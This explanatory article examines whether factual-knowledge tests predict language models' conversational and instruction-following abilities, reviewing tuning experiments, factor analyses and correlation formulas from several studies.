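Preference tuning on 20,000 added conversations raised the self-comparison score from 35.0 to 44.2, while MMLU stayed at 68.0 and IFEval changed by only 0.2 points. A tester who relied on factual questions would have seen no difference between the two versions of the model.

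A model's win rate against itself can also rise because its replies to single messages got worse. That did not happen here, as the model's score on the original test of single replies rose from 42.8 to 44.7.

Supervised fine-tuning raised the conversation score by almost 13 points but lowered the MMLU score by more than 5. A knowledge test would have shown the damage to the model's knowledge and missed the improvement in its conversations. Graf and colleagues suspect that training by imitation is more sensitive to the quality of the example replies.

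Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026), in *Found in Conversation*, trained five small models to recover the performance they had lost in sharded maths conversations. The first stage teaches a model to wait or ask for missing details until it has enough information to answer. The second stage gives the model the same problem as a list in one message and as a conversation, and trains it to make its final answer in the conversation resemble its own answer to the list, without using solutions from a stronger model.

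Chen and colleagues measure success by the share of the gap that the training closes:

recovery = (conversation score after training − conversation score before) / (list score before − conversation score before)

Before training, Phi-4's list score was 89.4 and its conversation score was 61.2, a gap of 28.2 points. Training raised the conversation score to 82.4, recovering 21.2 points, or 75% of the gap. This was the lowest recovery of the five results, and the two Llama models reached 100%.

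A one-message test can detect little of this, as the results for Llama-3.1-8B show. After the training, its score on the full problems rose from 72.5 to 73.8, a difference well within the range of chance, while its score in conversation rose from 44.7 to 71.7. The model could evidently solve many of the problems before the training, which taught it to do so when the details arrived separately.

The first stage alone raised the conversation score to 55.6. This stage mainly teaches a model not to answer too early, so the result is better evidence that early answers do harm than Laban and colleagues' comparison of early and late attempts. *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL* (2026) also trained models to hold off answering when information was missing, and raised performance on the sharded benchmark from 62.6% to 75.1%.

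Chen and colleagues tried four methods that required no training, including telling the models to wait until they had all the details, but these improved results only slightly or made them worse. The training lowered the smallest model's score on the list version, with Llama-3.2-3B falling from 60.2 to 52.6. All five models have 14 billion parameters or fewer, and the tests used about 100 maths problems with a cooperative simulated user, so the training may work less well with larger models or less helpful people.

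## Statistical studies of whether factual knowledge predicts other abilities

Graf and colleagues trained a small model to handle conversation better without changing its score on a knowledge exam. The two abilities could still be correlated across many models from different developers, because a developer with more money, data and computing power may build models that are better at everything. The best argument for single-fact tests is that, if all abilities rise together, a factual question would help predict the others even though it contains no instruction or conversation.

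### Correlation and the general factor

Correlation measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together. It runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no straight-line relationship. The table gives invented scores for four models on three tests.

| Model | Knowledge | Maths | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 30 | 60 |
| B | 50 | 45 | 50 |
| C | 60 | 50 | 80 |
| D | 70 | 75 | 70 |

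Knowledge has a correlation of 0.97 with maths and 0.60 with instruction following. The correlation between maths and instruction following is 0.41.

Factor analysis is a method for finding a few hidden variables, called factors, that could explain a pattern of correlations like this one. A related method, principal component analysis, combines the test scores into a weighted sum that captures as much of the variation between models as possible. A general factor is a single factor or component that accounts for much of the correlation between the tests. The idea goes back to the psychologist Charles Spearman, who observed in 1904 that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others.

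In the invented table, one component captures 97% of the variation in knowledge but only 52% of the variation in instruction following, so its 78% share of the total variation is weaker support for the quick test than it seems. Model B scores higher than A on knowledge but lower on instruction following, and the same is true of D compared with C. Choosing the model with the higher knowledge score would identify the better instruction follower in four of the six possible pairs.

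There is a general formula for this. If scores on two abilities follow the usual bell-shaped distribution with correlation r, the probability that the better of two random models on one ability is also better on the other is

1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

with the angle in radians. This gives 63% for a correlation of 0.4, 70% for 0.6 and 80% for 0.8. Being right nine times in ten requires a correlation of about 0.95.

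### One component for five benchmarks

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) provides some of the strongest evidence for a general factor. Krakauer collected published scores for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025, 19 of which had scores on all five benchmarks: MMLU, two sets of maths problems, a programming test and a set of graduate-level science questions. One component captured 90% of the variation, and all five benchmarks contributed to it almost equally. In people, a general factor typically accounts for 40% to 60% of the variation in mental test scores.

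Across the eight benchmarks with enough data, all 28 correlations between pairs of benchmarks were positive, and they averaged 0.82. At that level, a model that beats another on one benchmark would also beat it on a second about four times in five. Krakauer also cites an earlier analysis of 591 models in which a general factor explained about 66% of the variation.

None of the five benchmarks tests instruction following or conversation, so the 90% figure can't show whether knowledge predicts either.

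Comparing models from different years also inflates the figure because, as Krakauer acknowledges, language models from 2025 beat those from 2023 at nearly everything. Similarly, shoe size correlates strongly with vocabulary among children aged 4 to 14 because both increase with age, but it doesn't help identify the ten-year-old with the best vocabulary. A person choosing a chatbot today needs to know how abilities correlate among models of about the same age.

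Krakauer therefore repeated the analysis within shorter periods, using four of the benchmarks. One component captured 92% of the variation among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, and 64% among four models from September 2024 onwards. Models may have become more specialised since developers began training them to reason at length, but four models are too few to establish this, as Krakauer concedes. If four models had random scores on four benchmarks, the largest component would capture about 60% of the variation on average. The 64% is therefore poor evidence either that a general factor has weakened or that one still exists among the newer models.

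In the same data, scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, had a correlation of only 0.04 with scores on the programming test HumanEval, so a model's score on hard knowledge questions barely predicted its programming score. This figure is also uncertain, because Krakauer required at least five models for each pair of benchmarks, and with only five, the 95% confidence interval around 0.04 runs from about −0.87 to 0.89.

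### A hundred questions in place of thousands

Correlations between questions allow researchers to estimate a score on a large benchmark from a small part of it. Maia Polo and colleagues cite work that cut the computing needed for an evaluation by a factor of up to 140. A 140-fold reduction would mean asking 100 questions from a benchmark of 14,000.

Such methods usually start with the answers that many earlier models gave to every question. Researchers use these answers to fit an item response curve to each question. They then choose a small set of questions that represents the rest, give it to a new model, estimate the model's ability and predict how it would do on the remaining questions. The predictions may be inaccurate if the new model differs greatly from the earlier ones.

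This is a success for short tests, but it doesn't extend to a single question, because luck affects any one answer even if abilities are perfectly linked. Suppose a perfect general factor existed, so that the stronger of two models was stronger at everything. A tester asks both models a four-option question that the stronger one gets right 80% of the time and the weaker one 45% of the time. Only the stronger model would be right 44% of the time, only the weaker one 9% of the time, and they would tie the remaining 47% of the time.

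A small set of questions predicts only a score on the benchmark it came from. How well the result predicts instruction following depends on how strongly that ability correlates with the one the benchmark tests.

### Several factors instead of one

An early factor analysis by Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, found that a single factor was not enough to explain the differences in 29 models' scores on 27 tasks. The models, which included several versions of GPT-3, are now outdated. Three factors explained 82% of the variation: comprehension, reasoning and language modelling, which is the ability to predict the next token of ordinary text. Comprehension correlated with reasoning at 0.51 and with language modelling at 0.43. The correlation between reasoning and language modelling was 0.22, too weak to distinguish from zero with so few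 models.

One of the 27 tasks, WikiFact, tests factual recall and is the closest thing in these analyses to a set of single-fact tests. Its scores correlated at 0.84 with MMLU, 0.69 with school maths problems and 0.40 with a set of reasoning puzzles in ordinary language. By the formula above, the one with better recall of two models would also be the better puzzle solver about 63% of the time.

These correlations are rough. Two versions of InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, scored 3.1 and 3.6 on the reasoning factor, where the average is zero and the next best model scored 1.0. Two scores this extreme among 29 can shift a correlation considerably. The three-factor model also fitted the data poorly by the usual measures, although a second statistical method produced similar factors. Burnell and colleagues did not test instruction following, so they could not have found a factor for it.

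Maia Polo and colleagues designed a method, Sloth, that predicts a large model's benchmark scores from those of smaller models in the same family. It assumes that a few hidden skills determine the scores on 12 benchmarks, and three skills gave the best predictions. The researchers named these skills reasoning, knowledge and instruction following, based on which benchmarks depended on each. They then compared models before and after instruction tuning, which is training on examples of requests and good responses. In every family they examined, tuning greatly improved the instruction-following skill but had no consistent effect on knowledge.

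The names given to the three skills are a matter of judgement, however. Instruction following merges with other skills if the analysis allows only two, and the interpretation also fails if it allows four. Only one benchmark, IFEval, depends heavily on the instruction skill, which makes it hard to tell a general ability from one specific to IFEval. The knowledge skill is also doubtful, because it rests on three tests of common sense and basic science, while the MMLU exam counts mainly towards reasoning. Hardy and colleagues criticise related work on the same grounds, because it implied that a test of what pronouns refer to needs eight times as much general knowledge as MMLU-Pro does.

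### What size and tuning change

Hardy and colleagues have by far the most data: 4,287 entries on a public leaderboard of open models up to March 2025, with each model's answers to individual questions from six benchmarks. They drew small samples of questions hundreds of times and compared six possible structures, from one general ability to six unrelated ones. The structure they preferred, a bifactor model, gives each model a general ability g and a separate ability s for each benchmark. The probability of a right answer is

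P = 1/(1 + e^(−(a₀g + a₁s − b)))

This is the curve from item response theory with a second ability added and the guessing floor removed. The question's difficulty is b, and a₀ and a₁ measure how strongly the question depends on each ability. The separate ability for MMLU-Pro serves as a knowledge factor, and the one for IFEval as an instruction factor. Each covers what its benchmark's questions have in common beyond general ability.

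Hardy and colleagues then estimated how these abilities vary with a model's size and training.

| Difference between models | General factor | Knowledge factor | Instruction factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten times as many parameters | +1.05 | +0.52 | −0.08 |
| Chat formatting and instruction tuning | −0.22 | +0.08 | +1.82 |

The second row compares models that the leaderboard labels as using a chat template with models that lack the label. A chat template is the formatting that separates a user's messages from the model's, and models that use one are usually instruction-tuned.

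The numbers are not percentage points, but an example can convert them into success rates. If a model gets a knowledge question right half the time, and the question depends on the general and knowledge factors with a strength of 1 each, a model ten times as large would get it right about 83% of the time, because the gains on the two factors add up. On an instruction question with the same starting rate and strengths, the larger model would succeed about 73% of the time, and the whole gain would come from the general factor.

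Chat formatting and tuning show the opposite pattern. Models with the label would succeed on the instruction question about 83% of the time instead of 50%, but on the knowledge question about 47% of the time. A tester comparing two models of the same size, only one with the label, would therefore see almost no difference in knowledge but a very large difference in instruction following.

These results partly support the single-fact test. Larger models tend to be better at both recalling facts and following instructions, so knowledge predicts instruction following when models differ greatly in size. But the test does not detect the effects of the training that matters most for following instructions.

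The coefficient of 1.82 hardly changed across samples of questions. The coefficients of −0.08 and 0.08 were unstable, so their opposite signs matter little. Hardy and colleagues compared existing models and relied on labels of uncertain quality, so none of these results proves cause and effect. A separate label for chat models trained on people's preferences was associated with a lower instruction factor (−0.84), so the results do not show that every kind of tuning helps. Some of the 1.82 may also reflect training for IFEval itself, as in the experiments of Pyatkin and colleagues.

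Making models better at following instructions may even make them worse at reasoning about long stories. Models with the chat formatting label scored 1.03 lower on the factor for MuSR, a benchmark that requires this kind of reasoning.

The general factor could be stronger or weaker than the analysis suggests. Bifactor models tend to exaggerate it in studies of people, and nobody knows whether they do so for language models. However, all six structures underestimated how strongly questions from different benchmarks correlate.

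General ability predicted a model's approximate leaderboard standing well, but it was poor at identifying the very best models. When Hardy and colleagues ranked the models by general factor instead of leaderboard score, about 90% of the top tenth stayed in the top tenth, but only one of the roughly 43 models in the top 1% stayed in the top 1%.

### Size as the common cause

Kearns argues that a dominant factor in benchmark scores often just reflects the number of parameters. Psychologists' methods ignore size because people have no equivalent of it, so when researchers apply these methods to language models, the effect of size ends up in the dominant factor. Kearns built a statistical model in which size affects several abilities, and those abilities affect the scores, with some measurement error. The dominant factor disappeared in this model, which predicted scores on unfamiliar tasks better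 than an existing method that treats scores as free of error.

If two abilities correlate only because both depend on model size, the correlation does not help in choosing between models of the same size. Suppose size has a correlation of 0.8 with factual knowledge and 0.6 with instruction following, and nothing else connects knowledge to instruction following. The two will then have a correlation of 0.48 (0.8 × 0.6) across all models, but none among models of the same size.

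If Kearns is right, a factual question partly measures a model's size, though indirectly. Someone choosing between open models can look up their sizes, but developers of commercial models rarely publish them. A hard factual question could therefore be a useful clue to a commercial model's size, but only with web search off.

Newer evidence confirms that knowledge depends on model size more consistently than reasoning does. In *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 16 open-weight models on 24 benchmarks, classifying each benchmark as knowledge or reasoning by what most of its questions require. Within a model family, knowledge scores nearly always rose with size, while reasoning scores rose less steadily. From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, knowledge improved substantially and reasoning only modestly.

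The wording of a prompt can also change one ability without the other. When Wang and colleagues told the models to reason step by step, reasoning scores rose for 14 of the 16 models. Knowledge scores rose for 9, about as many as chance would produce, and the overall change in knowledge scores was not significant. Gekhman and colleagues did find that thinking helps models recall facts, but they used models with a built-in thinking mode and questions without answer options.

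For three of the models, Wang and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to predict the right option from the model's internal state before the model had written anything. For Qwen2.5-7B, the classifier beat a baseline that always picked the most common answer by 69 percentage points on a set of science facts, but by only 18 points on a set of logic problems. This fits the idea that a model can often look up a fact in one step but has to work out a logical conclusion as it writes. The wrong options in the logic problems also resemble the right ones more closely, which may account for part of the gap.

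### The models that people choose between

Most of these analyses measure knowledge with multiple-choice questions, which list the right answer among the options, unlike a question such as "What is the capital of Australia?" When Wang and colleagues replaced the right answer in science questions with "none of the above", accuracy dropped sharply for all six models. Adding "none of the above" as an extra wrong option had little effect. The models evidently relied on recognising the right answer in the list, so their scores may overstate how often they could have supplied it unprompted.

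Counting all 4,287 leaderboard entries as independent also makes the results look too precise, because many are modified copies or mixtures of a few base models. If the entries carried only as much information as 200 unrelated models, the error bars should be more than four times as wide. Hardy and colleagues partly allowed for this by grouping entries by contributor, but different contributors often start from the same base model.

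Nearly all the models in the larger datasets are open, and most are old. None of the analyses includes the strongest current models or uses a conversation benchmark. The most relevant figure for recent models is ListQA's correlation of 0.74 between knowledge and formatting, though its scoring may have inflated that figure. At that correlation, the more knowledgeable of two models would also be better at formatting about three-quarters of the time.

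The correlation is probably lower among the best models, even if the underlying relationship is the same, because they differ less in knowledge. If u is the spread of knowledge among the best models divided by the spread among all models, a correlation of r across all models shrinks to

ru/√(1 − r² + r²u²)

If the correlation across all models is 0.8, it falls to about 0.41 among models with a third of the spread in factual knowledge. The more knowledgeable of two models in that narrower group would be the better instruction follower about 63% of the time, compared with 80% across all models. Hard factual questions can therefore be a reasonable way to tell a weak model from a strong one, but of little help in choosing between two leading chatbots.
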